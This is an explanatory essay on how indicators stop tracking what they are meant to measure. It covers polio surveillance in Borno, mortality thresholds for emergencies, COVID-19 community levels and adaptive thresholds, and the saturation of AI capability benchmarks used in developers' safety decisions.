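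The earlier record is therefore more informative. *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Etsano, Shuaib and colleagues, 2013) gives figures for 2012, and later reports with the same title (Etsano, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014, 2015) continue the series. The "high-risk states" in the table are 11 northern states, including Borno. The last column covers the whole country, with figures up to 2014 from the same series and figures for 2016 from Maes and colleagues.

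| Year | The two standard indicators | Wild viruses with signs of long undetected spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 82% of high-risk states met both targets | 10 of 103 |
| 2013 | All 11 high-risk states met both | 10 of 53 |
| 2014 | All 11 met both | 2 of 6 |
| 2015 | All 11 met both; Borno's rate was 17.0 (January to July) | No wild virus found |
| 2016 | Borno: rate 27.0, adequate samples 95% | 3 of 4 |

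The 2012 report doesn't identify the states that missed a target. But Hamisu, Johnson and colleagues (2016) found in *Strategies for Improving Polio Surveillance Performance in the Security-Challenged Nigerian States* that Borno met the minimum paralysis rate every year from 2009 to 2014. So the indicators were good before the discovery as well as after it. In 2015, Borno's rate was more than eight times the international minimum.

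But the share of viruses with genetic signs of long undetected spread rose from about 10% in 2012 to 19% in 2013 and 33% in 2014. The 2014 figure is based on only six viruses, and the number with these signs didn't rise, so this doesn't prove that surveillance was getting worse. Etsano and colleagues did notice the conflict with the indicators, and warned in both 2014 and 2015 that gaps remained even though the states met their targets.

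Hamisu and colleagues were more optimistic. They concluded that surveillance in Borno and two neighbouring states had improved every year, and that insecurity was not an absolute barrier to good surveillance. Their article appeared in April 2016, three months before the first of the four children fell ill. From 2014 health workers were supposed to take stool samples from three contacts of each paralysed child, but in Borno they collected only 43% of the expected number, which Hamisu and colleagues blamed on displacement and insecurity.

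### How a state could meet the target without reaching half its settlements

Boko Haram's insurgency had closed much of Borno to the polio programme. According to Bolu and colleagues, health workers could not enter 60% of Borno's settlements in September 2015, the month Nigeria came off the list of polio-endemic countries. The programme did no work in the areas that insurgents held.

The paralysis rate could remain high because it was an average for the whole state:

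state rate = share of children within reach × rate found among them + share out of reach × rate found among them

The target depended little on access. Suppose that health workers could not reach half of the children and that nobody reported a case from that half. The 2015 rate of 17 would then mean a rate of 34 among the children they could reach (0.5 × 34 + 0.5 × 0). At that rate, the state would have met the minimum of 2 even if health workers had been able to reach only 6% of its children. These shares are hypothetical, since 60% of settlements need not contain 60% of children.

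The stool indicator was even less sensitive to the problem. Its denominator includes only reported cases of paralysis in children, so an unreported child in a closed village doesn't affect it, just as a hidden body didn't affect the burial figure in Liberia.

Reviewers sent to Borno after the discovery also found inconsistent reporting in fully accessible places, so closed areas weren't the only weakness. Maes and colleagues add that some children counted in a high paralysis rate may not have had the condition, so the rate can be high even when cases are missed.

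Sewage testing can detect infections that clinics miss, because infected people shed the virus whether or not it paralyses them. Borno began testing in October 2013, but only in the state capital and a neighbouring district, both urban. No sewage sample in Nigeria contained wild poliovirus after May 2014. Like the clinic data, Borno's sewage samples came from the accessible part of the state, so the agreement between the two measures was weaker evidence than it seemed.

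Displaced people eventually brought the virus to places where health workers could find it. All four cases were detected in accessible areas, but the families of the third and fourth children had fled from inaccessible ones. About 2.1 million people had been displaced within Nigeria. This movement made population estimates unreliable and could spread the virus to new places, but the programme also learned something from it about areas it couldn't enter. Two of the four children had never received polio vaccine, and the other two had not completed the course.

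### Better surveillance and the 2020 certification

After the discovery, the programme tried to measure the areas it had been missing. Wiesen, Dankoli and colleagues (2022) describe this work in *Conducting public health surveillance in areas of armed conflict*, drawing on interviews with 16 people involved and a review of 15 documents. The programme recruited residents of closed areas, who looked for paralysed children and negotiated with insurgents to bring the children out for examination. Analysts used satellite images to find inhabited settlements and estimate their populations, and managers began to count the places that surveillance had reached.

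That last indicator measures what the old ones had missed. Wiesen and colleagues judge that the new methods made surveillance more sensitive, but their evidence is mostly the views of people who worked in or alongside the programme. A later edition of *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* gives some independent support. It records that 1,018 informants reported 220 verified paralysis cases in Borno from January 2018 to May 2019.

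The standard rate barely reflected this improvement. It was 17.0 in 2015, 24.5 in both 2017 and 2018, and 19.6 in early 2019. Someone who saw only these figures could not have known that the programme had gone from no presence in insurgent-held areas to a network of informants there.

In August 2020 an independent commission certified the WHO's African region as free of wild polio, four years after the last case in Borno. The usual rule required three years without a case and good surveillance. Most of the argument over Borno was about whether surveillance there was good enough.

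Kalkowska and Thompson (2020), in *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission*, estimated how much the quality of surveillance matters. They simulated the spread of polio in Borno and neighbouring Yobe 1,000 times, with some groups cut off from vaccinators and health workers. They then looked at every simulated period of t months without a detected case and calculated

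confidence that the virus has gone = 1 − (periods of t months in which it was still spreading ÷ all periods of t months)

With perfect surveillance, it took 16 to 19 months to reach 95% confidence that type 1 virus was absent. Imperfect surveillance added up to 22 months, for a total of at most about three and a half years. A four-year wait was therefore long enough under the model's assumptions.

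The same model helps to explain the mistake of 2015. Under the conditions of 2014 to 2016, confidence that the virus was gone reached 95% only after 2.42 years without a case, but the two states had gone 2.18 years when the first child fell ill in July 2016. In 19.5% of the simulations, the virus kept spreading at a low level and caused an outbreak in 2016. Kalkowska and Thompson built this model after the 2016 cases were discovered, so they knew which groups to treat as cut off. A 2015 analysis using different methods had estimated very high confidence that the virus would be gone from Nigeria if no case appeared by the end of that year.

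There was still reason for doubt in 2020. Wiesen and colleagues interviewed people between April and August, and one respondent said that only 6 of Borno's 27 districts were fully accessible and that up to 45% of its area was not. The programme had counted eight fully accessible districts at the end of 2017, so access had not obviously improved. The case for certification therefore depended heavily on the informants, but it was still much stronger than in 2015, when the programme had no information from the insurgent-held areas and treated two good indicators as though they covered those areas.

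### When does a death rate signal an emergency?

Deaths measure harm much more directly than beds or stool samples do, but a fixed threshold can still mislead. Aid agencies have long treated a crude death rate (deaths at all ages and from all causes) of 1 per 10,000 people per day as the sign of an emergency. An alternative is to declare an emergency when the death rate reaches twice its usual local level, or baseline.

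The two rules agree when the baseline is 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people per day, which is about 18 per 1,000 a year. Many countries now have a much lower rate. Take a country where 4 people in every 1,000 die in a normal year, often because the population is young:

4 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 365 × 10,000 ≈ 0.11 deaths per 10,000 people per day

If 100,000 people from this country are living in a camp, the three levels are as follows.

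| | Rate per 10,000 per day | Deaths per day in the camp |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Twice the baseline | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Fixed threshold | 1 | 10 |

Mortality would have to rise about ninefold to cross the fixed threshold. If 5 people died each day for three months, the camp would lose about 350 more people than usual, but anyone who relied on the threshold would see no emergency. The threshold alone would cause this error, since every death could be counted correctly.

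A threshold of double the baseline can cause false alarms when the expected number of deaths is small. In a camp of 20,000 people with this baseline, one would expect about 1.5 deaths a week, and chance alone would produce three or more in roughly one week out of five. Counting over a month would reduce the false alarms to about one month in a hundred, but would also delay a genuine warning. The fixed threshold would require 14 deaths in a week, which would almost never happen by chance.

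A relative rule also needs a trustworthy baseline. War may have destroyed the records, and a camp may contain people from several regions with different death rates. If the baseline was measured during a long crisis, a death rate that is already too high will count as normal. The fixed threshold is a reasonable fallback where nobody knows the baseline, but in a low-mortality country with good records, responders have little reason to wait until the death rate reaches it.

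Either rule requires a population count, but in the five crises that Altare and colleagues studied, organisations used population estimates for planning and budgets and rarely to calculate outcome or impact indicators.

### Keeping the question and changing the method

Altare and colleagues have proposed a way to keep measuring outcomes when the usual method stops working. They sorted the 800 indicators from their review by subject and by what they measured. About 40% measured people's health, 40% coverage, and 20% the quality of care. They then consulted more than 100 humanitarian workers in the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan, Uganda, Jordan and Turkey about which indicators were practical.

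Altare and colleagues distinguish four situations, based on whether staff can reach the population or its clinics and whether they have enough money, time and skilled people. In each situation, staff try to measure the same thing with whatever method is feasible. The researchers set out these methods in tables for 56 health outcomes, including antenatal care.

| Situation | Coverage: share of women with at least four visits | Quality: whether staff check blood pressure |
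|---|---|---|
| Good access, enough resources | Survey of the population | Random sample of clinics |
| Poor access, enough resources | Routine clinic records | Routine records, or a sample of clinics contacted remotely |
| Good access, few resources | Small samples that classify an area | Small samples that classify clinics |
| Poor access, few resources | Reports from a few selected clinics | Whether the clinic has a working blood pressure device |

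The last cell is an exception because the indicator changes. Owning a device is an input, and a clinic could own one and never use it. Altare and colleagues accept this limitation because they think checking what staff do would be too difficult in such a place. They suggest asking, where possible, how often staff use the device.

The interviews also suggest that difficult conditions only partly explain why agencies fail to measure outcomes. Agencies rarely surveyed households in Jordan, where staff could reach people, but did so regularly in north-western Syria, even during the crisis. Surveys everywhere depended on outside funding.

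The scheme would have helped more in Borno than in Liberia. In Borno the programme still had to measure the same thing but needed a method that worked in closed areas, which the informants later provided. In Liberia the bed count was accurate, and officials could not have learned by counting beds better that they needed fewer of them. They would have had to measure something else, such as occupancy or new infections.

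Altare and colleagues acknowledge that access and resources are a simplification of the many ways crises differ, and that their measures of quality leave out the patient's experience. No agency had yet used their whole scheme over a long period, so there is no evidence that it leads to better decisions.

The hardest problem arises when a place moves from one situation to another. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of pregnant women in a district made four antenatal visits. Fighting then closes the roads, and staff switch to clinic records, which show that 80% of registered women made four visits. If only three quarters of pregnant women register, and none of the others make four visits, coverage is still 60% (0.75 × 0.80), and the apparent improvement comes entirely from the change of method. In such cases, Altare and colleagues recommend judging antenatal care as a whole, using several kinds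 of data and the opinions of people who know the area, but this leaves more to judgement when the situation is changing fastest.

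## Which COVID-19 indicators kept predicting severe illness and death?

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, officials watched reported cases partly because deaths tended to follow them. People usually test positive before they are ill enough to need a hospital, and most who die do so some weeks later. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compared its local measures with deaths, hospital admissions and bed use one to six weeks later. Its *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels and Making Public Health Recommendations* (2022) reports that the correlation was highest at three weeks, which gives officials some time to act.

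A forecast like this can work even if laboratories miss most infections, as long as they keep missing about the same share. The disease also has to stay about equally deadly, because

deaths per reported case = deaths per infection ÷ share of infections detected

In the invented example below, 30,000 people catch the virus every week. At first, laboratories detect one in three infections, and one in 200 infected people dies.

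| | Share detected | Reported cases | Resulting deaths | Deaths per 1,000 reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 in 3 | 10,000 | 150 | 15 |
| Detection falls | 1 in 10 | 3,000 | 150 | 50 |
| Detection falls and the disease becomes 70% less deadly | 1 in 10 | 3,000 | 45 | 15 |
| Detection falls and the disease becomes 90% less deadly | 1 in 10 | 3,000 | 15 | 5 |

Suppose 30,000 people are infected each week and a third of them are detected, giving 10,000 reported cases. If detection falls to a tenth, reported cases drop by 70%, to 3,000, although the virus is spreading exactly as before. Infections would have to reach 100,000 a week before reported cases returned to 10,000. If the disease also becomes 70% less deadly, the two changes happen to cancel, and the old ratio of deaths to reported cases still predicts deaths correctly. If it becomes 90% less deadly, the old ratio predicts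 three times as many deaths as occur.

### Detection, home tests and milder illness

The United States got better at detecting infections during 2020, but detection later got worse. *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020 for US states*, a modelling study, estimates that the typical state detected 13.2% of infections from March to May 2020. It estimates that the national figure was between 24% and 35% from September to the end of the year. If detection rose from 13.2% to 30%, reported cases would more than double even if the number of infections stayed the same. In spring 2020, estimated detection ranged from 3.2% in one state to 39.7% in another, so reported cases were a poor way to compare states. These estimates are rather uncertain and depend on the modellers' assumptions about the share of infected people who die.

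Home tests then reduced the share of infections that official counts detected. Rader, Gertz and colleagues (2022) report in *Use of At-Home COVID-19 Tests* that demand for these tests grew as the Delta and Omicron variants emerged in 2021. Most people who test themselves at home don't tell a health department. In the US group studied in *Unreported SARS-CoV-2 Home Testing and Test Positivity*, home tests made up more than 80% of the tests people mentioned by summer 2022. If home and laboratory tests were equally likely to be positive and nobody reported a home result, official counts would have included fewer than one in five of the group's positive tests. The participants were probably keener on testing than most Americans, so official counts probably included a larger share of positive tests nationally.

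*Tracking COVID-19 Infections Using Survey Data on Rapid At-Home Tests* shows most clearly when official case counts began to track infections less closely. The researchers surveyed about 307,000 Americans in 17 rounds between June 2020 and January 2023 and asked whether they had tested positive. Until January 2022, the case numbers inferred from the survey had a correlation of 0.96 with the official counts. The correlation was 0.55 after February 2022, soon after the federal government began sending out home tests on a large scale. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from few survey rounds, but the average correlation within states also fell, from 0.88 to 0.48.

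Home testing also distorted the share of laboratory tests that were positive, which officials had used alongside case counts. *The Importance of Incorporating At-Home Testing Into SARS-CoV-2 Point Prevalence Estimates* compared both measures with infections in a US cohort in February 2022. It found that case counts missed infections and that the share of positive tests was higher than the share of people infected.

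Even where mass testing was extensive, how much warning reported cases provided kept changing. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months* compared reported cases in England with REACT-1, a survey that swabbed people whether or not they felt ill. Cases ran about three days behind the survey in 2020, seven days ahead in the first half of 2021, and one day behind from September 2021 to March 2022. The two series still moved together closely, though least closely in the last period.

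Meanwhile, the illness became less deadly because more people had immunity from vaccines or earlier infections, doctors had better treatments, and Omicron was less severe than Delta. *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic* (Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield, 2023) notes that a given number of cases or admissions led to fewer deaths under Omicron than in earlier waves. The United States was therefore closer to the last row of the table than to the second. Reported cases understated infections, but applying the earlier ratio of deaths to reported cases would still have overestimated deaths.

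### The Community Levels of February 2022

From September 2020, CDC judged local risk by the number of new cases per 100,000 people in the past week and the share of laboratory tests that were positive. In February 2022, it introduced the COVID-19 Community Levels, which classified every US county as low, medium or high. CDC advised everyone in high-level counties to wear a mask indoors in public.

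The level depended on hospital admissions and the share of staffed beds occupied by COVID-19 patients, and the number of cases determined which thresholds applied.

| New cases per 100,000 in a week | Input | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | Admissions per 100,000 in a week | Under 10 | 10 to 19.9 | 20 or more |
| | Share of beds | Under 10% | 10% to 14.9% | 15% or more |
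| 200 or more | Admissions per 100,000 in a week | Not possible | Under 10 | 10 or more |
| | Share of beds | Not possible | Under 10% | 10% or more |

If admissions and beds pointed to different levels, the higher one counted.

CDC gave two reasons for the change. First, its aim had changed. In its public announcement, *Your COVID-19 Community Level* (2022), CDC accepted that the country could not prevent every case and emphasized severe illness and pressure on hospitals. Second, the old numbers had become worse evidence of risk. In its longer technical explanation, CDC pointed out that infections in a largely immune population were more often mild or free of symptoms. It dropped test positivity because so many people were testing at home. It used death rates only to check the other measures, because deaths come late and are few in a small county.

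CDC compared the old and new systems by pairing counties at different levels and measuring how often the county at the higher level had the worse outcome three weeks later. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For intensive care use, admissions and hospital beds, the old system averaged 0.65 to 0.69, while early versions of the new one averaged 0.71 to 0.80. The gain for deaths was small, from 0.60–0.61 to 0.63–0.65. The final version scored about 0.7 for deaths and 0.86 for hospital beds.

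CDC chose the thresholds using data from March 2021 to January 2022 and calculated these scores from the same period, so the scores don't show how well the levels would predict severe illness and death in new conditions. They also measure only how well the levels rank risk, so they would stay the same even if "high" came to indicate half as much danger everywhere.

Home testing could also affect the levels by leaving cases unreported. A county with 12 admissions per 100,000 and 8% of its beds in use would be high if it reported 250 cases per 100,000 but medium if it reported 150. Mokhtar, Parpia and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the United States definitions for COVID-19 community risk levels*, don't expect home testing to bias the levels because they rely on severe outcomes. That is mostly true, but unreported cases can lower a county's level if they keep its reported total below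 200.

Admissions were also an imperfect indicator because hospitals commonly tested all their patients, so the count included people admitted for other reasons, such as a broken leg, who happened to have the virus. CDC argued that these patients still burden a hospital because staff have to isolate them. But their number is a poor guide to how many people will die of COVID-19, and their share of admissions is likely to grow as infections become milder.

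### How well did the levels warn of deaths?

Joshua Salomon and Alyssa Bilinski evaluated CDC's community levels in 2022, treating them as an imperfect medical test for high mortality. They identified times when a state or county moved up to high after at least a week at a lower level, then checked deaths three weeks later. According to Xiang's summary in *The CDC implements a community-level metrics program to inform COVID-19 policy*, those deaths averaged 2.6 per 100,000 people per week, with a median of 2.4. In a country of 330 million people, 2.6 would mean about 8,600 deaths a week. In their later paper, Bilinski and her co-authors set the threshold for high mortality at 1 death per 100,000 people per week, with reference to the peak of a severe season of influenza and another common respiratory virus. The death rate three weeks after a typical move to high was therefore more than twice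 that threshold.

Rules with lower thresholds for admissions or cases identified more of the places that later had high mortality, and a larger share of the places they didn't flag avoided it. CDC's levels produced fewer false alarms, and a larger share of the places they flagged later had high mortality. According to Mokhtar and colleagues, the evaluation found that elevated mortality followed roughly 70% of the CDC levels' warnings for counties.

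Whether the choice was a good one depends on whether a missed warning is worse than a false one, so the evaluation doesn't show that CDC chose badly. A false alarm that leads to free test kits does much less harm than one that closes schools. CDC never said how it weighed the two errors, and it didn't tie "high" to a specific death rate, so nobody could check whether the thresholds matched its intentions.

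### Thresholds that move with the data

Bilinski and colleagues proposed that a warning should always predict the same level of mortality, while the threshold for issuing it can change. They define high mortality as more than 1 COVID-19 death per 100,000 people in a week, and very high mortality as more than 2. The goal is to predict from this week's data whether a place will have high or very high mortality in three weeks.

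They also required the people using the rule to state how they weigh the errors. Let S be the cost of acting when there was no need, and B the net benefit of acting in time, meaning the harm avoided minus the cost of the measures. If p is the probability of high mortality, acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected waste:

p × B > (1 − p) × S

Writing w for B ÷ S, this becomes

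p > 1 ÷ (1 + w)

The paper tries three weights.

| Preference | w | Warn when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't cry wolf": a missed alarm is half as bad as a false one | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Neutral: both are equally bad | 1 | 1/2 |
| "Better safe than sorry": a missed alarm is twice as bad | 2 | 1/3 |

The procedure then runs every week. In its simplest form, with admissions as the only input, it works like this:

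1. Take the four most recent weeks of deaths in every state (or county) and match each with the admissions from three weeks earlier.
2. Fit a logistic regression to these pairs. This produces a curve that turns a number of admissions into a probability of high mortality three weeks later.
3. Put this week's admissions into the curve to get the probability for three weeks from now.
4. Warn every place where the probability exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + w).
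5. The following week, drop the oldest week of data, add the newest and fit the curve again.

Bilinski and colleagues tried between 4 and 12 weeks of past data and picked the length that worked best in 2021.

Suppose the fitted curve is

log-odds of high mortality = −4 + 0.4 × admissions per 100,000

A probability of 1/2 corresponds to log-odds of zero, so the neutral threshold is 10 admissions. With "better safe than sorry" it is about 8.3, and with "don't cry wolf" about 11.7. If a new treatment then halves deaths per admission, it takes twice as many admissions to produce the same mortality. Once the data reflect this, the coefficient on admissions falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the neutral threshold rises to 20. In this invented example, the threshold adjusts without anyone having to know why the relationship changed.

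### Fixed and adaptive rules compared

The researchers used data from April to December 2021 to choose the best fixed thresholds for cases, admissions and several combinations of these with bed use, then tested all the rules on data from January to September 2022. The table shows how often each type of rule was right about high mortality under the neutral weighting, counting each place in proportion to its population.

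| | April–December 2021 | January–September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| States, fixed thresholds | 83–87% | 45–68% |
| States, adaptive | 86–89% | 77–83% |
| Counties, fixed thresholds | 73–75% | 54–70% |
| Counties, adaptive | up to 77% | up to 75% |

Fixed and adaptive rules performed almost the same in 2021, and nobody could have predicted from those results which fixed rules would fail. In the 2022 test period, mortality was high in about 41% of state-weeks, so a rule that never gave a warning would have been right about 59% of the time, and some fixed rules were less accurate than that.

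A threshold of 5 admissions per 100,000 was the best of the fixed admission thresholds in three quarters of the study period, with an accuracy above 90% in states, but the worst from April to September 2022, when its accuracy was below 50%. Admissions rose past 5 per 100,000 in the summer wave, but mortality stayed lower than in earlier waves, so most of the threshold's alarms were false.

CDC's levels held up better in 2022 than most of the fixed rules, probably because their admission thresholds were higher. The adaptive approach still beat them by 12 percentage points in states and 6 in counties. To check whether this advantage came from starting the comparison with pre-Omicron data, the researchers repeated the exercise with a training period from mid-December 2021 to mid-February 2022. The advantage grew slightly, to 14 points in states and 7 in counties. Adaptive rules also did better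 under both other weightings and when predicting intensive care admissions.

The adaptive rules needed only one of CDC's three inputs, hospital admissions. For states in 2022, a version that used admissions without case or bed data was right 83% of the time, the same as a version that used all three. Both versions also used whether mortality was already high. Health departments with little money could stop collecting case and bed data without losing accuracy.

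That extra piece may explain much of the success. Bilinski and colleagues also tested a simple rule that predicts high mortality in three weeks if a place has high mortality now. For states in 2022, it did better than any other fixed rule and came within about three points of the best adaptive ones. In 2021, when waves rose and fell more sharply, it was one of the worst. The case for adaptive rules therefore rests more on their doing well in both periods than on their beating every alternative in each.

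Admissions kept predicting deaths, although the number of deaths that followed a given number of admissions changed. The link remained strong enough to use as long as someone kept measuring it.

### When adaptive thresholds would fail

Adaptive thresholds only help when the relationship between admissions and deaths is changing. In simulations where it stayed the same, they did no better than a fixed threshold. When the simulated waves were extremely sharp, they did worse, because the recent data contained too few places near the threshold to show where it should be.

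Rules retrained on the latest four weeks of data are also slow to adjust to a sudden change. Suppose a new variant makes hospital patients twice as likely to die from week 0 onwards. The resulting deaths start to appear in week 3, so the training data don't reflect the variant at all until then, and all four weeks reflect it only in week 6. Until week 6, the rule would underestimate the danger. Bilinski and colleagues accept this and suggest that officials facing an unusually lethal variant should act before the data show it. They describe metrics based on mortality as a "fire alarm" that goes off once a surge has begun, not a forecast of the next one.

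The method depends even more on prompt and complete reports of deaths. By the time of the study, many US counties had begun to report deaths less often. If hospitals changed how often they report admissions, someone would also have to adjust the method by hand. Nobody has shown how well the method works in live use. The researchers tested it on past data downloaded in October 2022, which may have included late reports that officials would not have had at the time.

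A moving threshold is also harder to explain. If 12 admissions per 100,000 called for masks in January but not in March, many people would suspect officials of changing the rules to suit themselves. Bilinski and colleagues acknowledge the worry about "moving the goalposts" and think transparency is the answer. Their argument is reasonable because "high" always refers to the same expected death rate under their method. A fixed threshold keeps the same number while the danger it represents changes, which is arguably more misleading, though less obvious.

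Fixed thresholds didn't give the public much stability either. Mokhtar and colleagues applied CDC's definitions to two years of data and found that about 25% of counties changed level from one week to the next. Only 30% of counties at the medium level stayed there throughout a three-week period, though lowering the bed threshold from 10% to 5% raised that share to 45%. Some of the instability came from gaps in the data, since exact numbers weren't published for hospitals with fewer than four COVID-19 patients and the researchers had to simulate them. Mokhtar and colleagues worry that frequent changes make people less willing to follow advice, and a threshold that moves every week could make this worse. Bilinski and colleagues found that a version with quarterly updates was only slightly less accurate, which might be a sensible compromise.

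### What replaced the Community Levels

The Community Levels ended with the US public health emergency on 11 May 2023. CDC's archived dataset, *United States COVID-19 Community Levels by County* (2025), records that reporting of total cases and deaths stopped that day. CDC replaced the levels with a measure based on hospital admissions alone and kept the thresholds fixed at 10 and 20 per 100,000 people a week. This fits the finding that admissions were enough, but CDC did not adopt thresholds that move with mortality, and such thresholds became harder to calculate once the old death reports ended.

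CDC has since changed the thresholds too. Its Hospital Admissions Level now has separate ones for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). CDC bases them on past admissions, so "high" means that admissions are above what is typical for that virus in that area. The level isn't tied to a death rate, so if a new variant made hospitalized patients twice as likely to die, the same number of admissions would still produce the same level.

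## Do AI capability benchmarks last long enough to inform decisions about risk?

AI companies use capability benchmarks partly to decide how much protection a new model needs. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic both have policies that list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards for models that have them. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, the company treats its GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.)

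### How a low score rules out a danger

Lawrence Chan works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, he explains that companies implicitly rely on low scores to argue that a model is safe. They reason that a model that can't do well on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a bioweapon.

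The argument works as long as dangerous models nearly always pass the test and many harmless ones fail. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous and 95 of those pass. If only 270 of the 900 harmless models pass, a model that fails has less than a 1% chance of being dangerous (5 in 635). Models then improve until 855 of the harmless ones pass. Now a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous whether it passes (95 in 950) or fails (5 in 50), which is the same as the chance before testing.

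A near-perfect score therefore removes a reason for thinking that a model is safe, but doesn't show that it's dangerous. The developer can then either add safeguards or look for other evidence. According to the *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would give meaningful help with biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

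### The tests that Claude Opus 5 outgrew

Anthropic used to give its models a set of automated research tasks to rule out that they could speed up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, states that these tasks no longer provide evidence that the model falls short of the company's risk thresholds. Opus 5 missed the human performance threshold on only two of the tasks. The table includes both, along with some of the tasks it passed.

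| Task | Threshold (equivalent human effort) | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a small, demanding program | 300 times faster (40 hours) | 372 | 431 | 449 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 4 times faster (4 to 8 hours) | 51 | 70 | 69 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | Score of 12 (4 hours) | 24.7 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| Forecasting from past data (lower is better) | Error below 5.3 (40 hours) | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.68 |
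| Writing a compiler | 90% of complex tests (40 hours) | 70.4% | 85.3% | 80.9% |

Even the two remaining tasks are hard to interpret. Opus 5 missed the forecasting threshold that the older Opus 4.7 had passed, although Anthropic considers Opus 5 much stronger overall.

Under Anthropic's policy, the AI research threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Anthropic had no useful test for the first condition, so it relied mostly on its staff's experience of working with Opus 5, which suggested that the model was nowhere near replacing senior researchers. For the second condition, it used an index of dozens of benchmarks, along with internal productivity measures that it has only partly published, and found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could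 attribute to AI.

The index is probably better evidence than a saturated test, but it's much harder for outsiders to check. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic checking it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that scores on the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors).

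METR's data include unreleased models that finished training after July, so this doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong then. Part of the acceleration had causes other than AI, so AI's share must be smaller than 1.9. But the interval extends well below and well above two, so the index can't show whether progress has doubled.

The biology tests in the Opus 5 system card had a similar problem. Anthropic counts 0.80 as a notable score on two long virology tasks, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. Across the automated biology tests, it did about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 less capable, partly because of a small experiment in protein design. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and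 none in another, because it got stuck checking its own work.

The experiment included only three attempts, and the two by Opus 5 used an early version of the model. But it revealed a weakness that the short, well-defined tests had missed. As benchmarks saturate, developers may have to rely more on long, expensive tests that they can run only a few times.

### How many months does a benchmark last?

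Harder benchmarks have not lasted long either. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. OpenAI says Astra also reached the ceiling of ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

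| Benchmark | Earlier | Later | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench, correcting laboratory instructions | Released July 2024 | 75% in September 2024 (experts: about 79%) | 2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% in July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 | 14 |
| CyberGym, reproducing known software flaws | 66% in February 2026 | Anthropic drops it as saturated in July 2026 | 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar puzzle games | 0.50% in March 2026 | 62.7% in September 2026 | 6 |
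| ExploitBench | Published May 2026 | 100% in September 2026 | 4 |

People write more about benchmarks on which models quickly reach top scores, so these examples are not a random sample. Models can still improve on some tests. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of attacks on software, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship.

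Whether a few months is long enough depends on the decision. A company that releases a model every couple of months can use a benchmark that lasts five months for two or three release decisions. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in the five months between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. Legislation is much slower. The EU adopted its AI Act before any of the benchmarks in the table came out, so it was sensible for the Act to refer to benchmarks in general rather than name particular ones.

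A low score is also a poor guide to how soon models will reach a high one. In March 2026, a regulator who saw a score of 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 could reasonably have assumed that high scores were years away.

### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It presents the tasks, carries out the model's actions and determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use.

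ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense long conversations.

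| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Whether the benchmark is saturated depends on the harness, which mattered more than how hard the model reasoned. Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning on the Standard one. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

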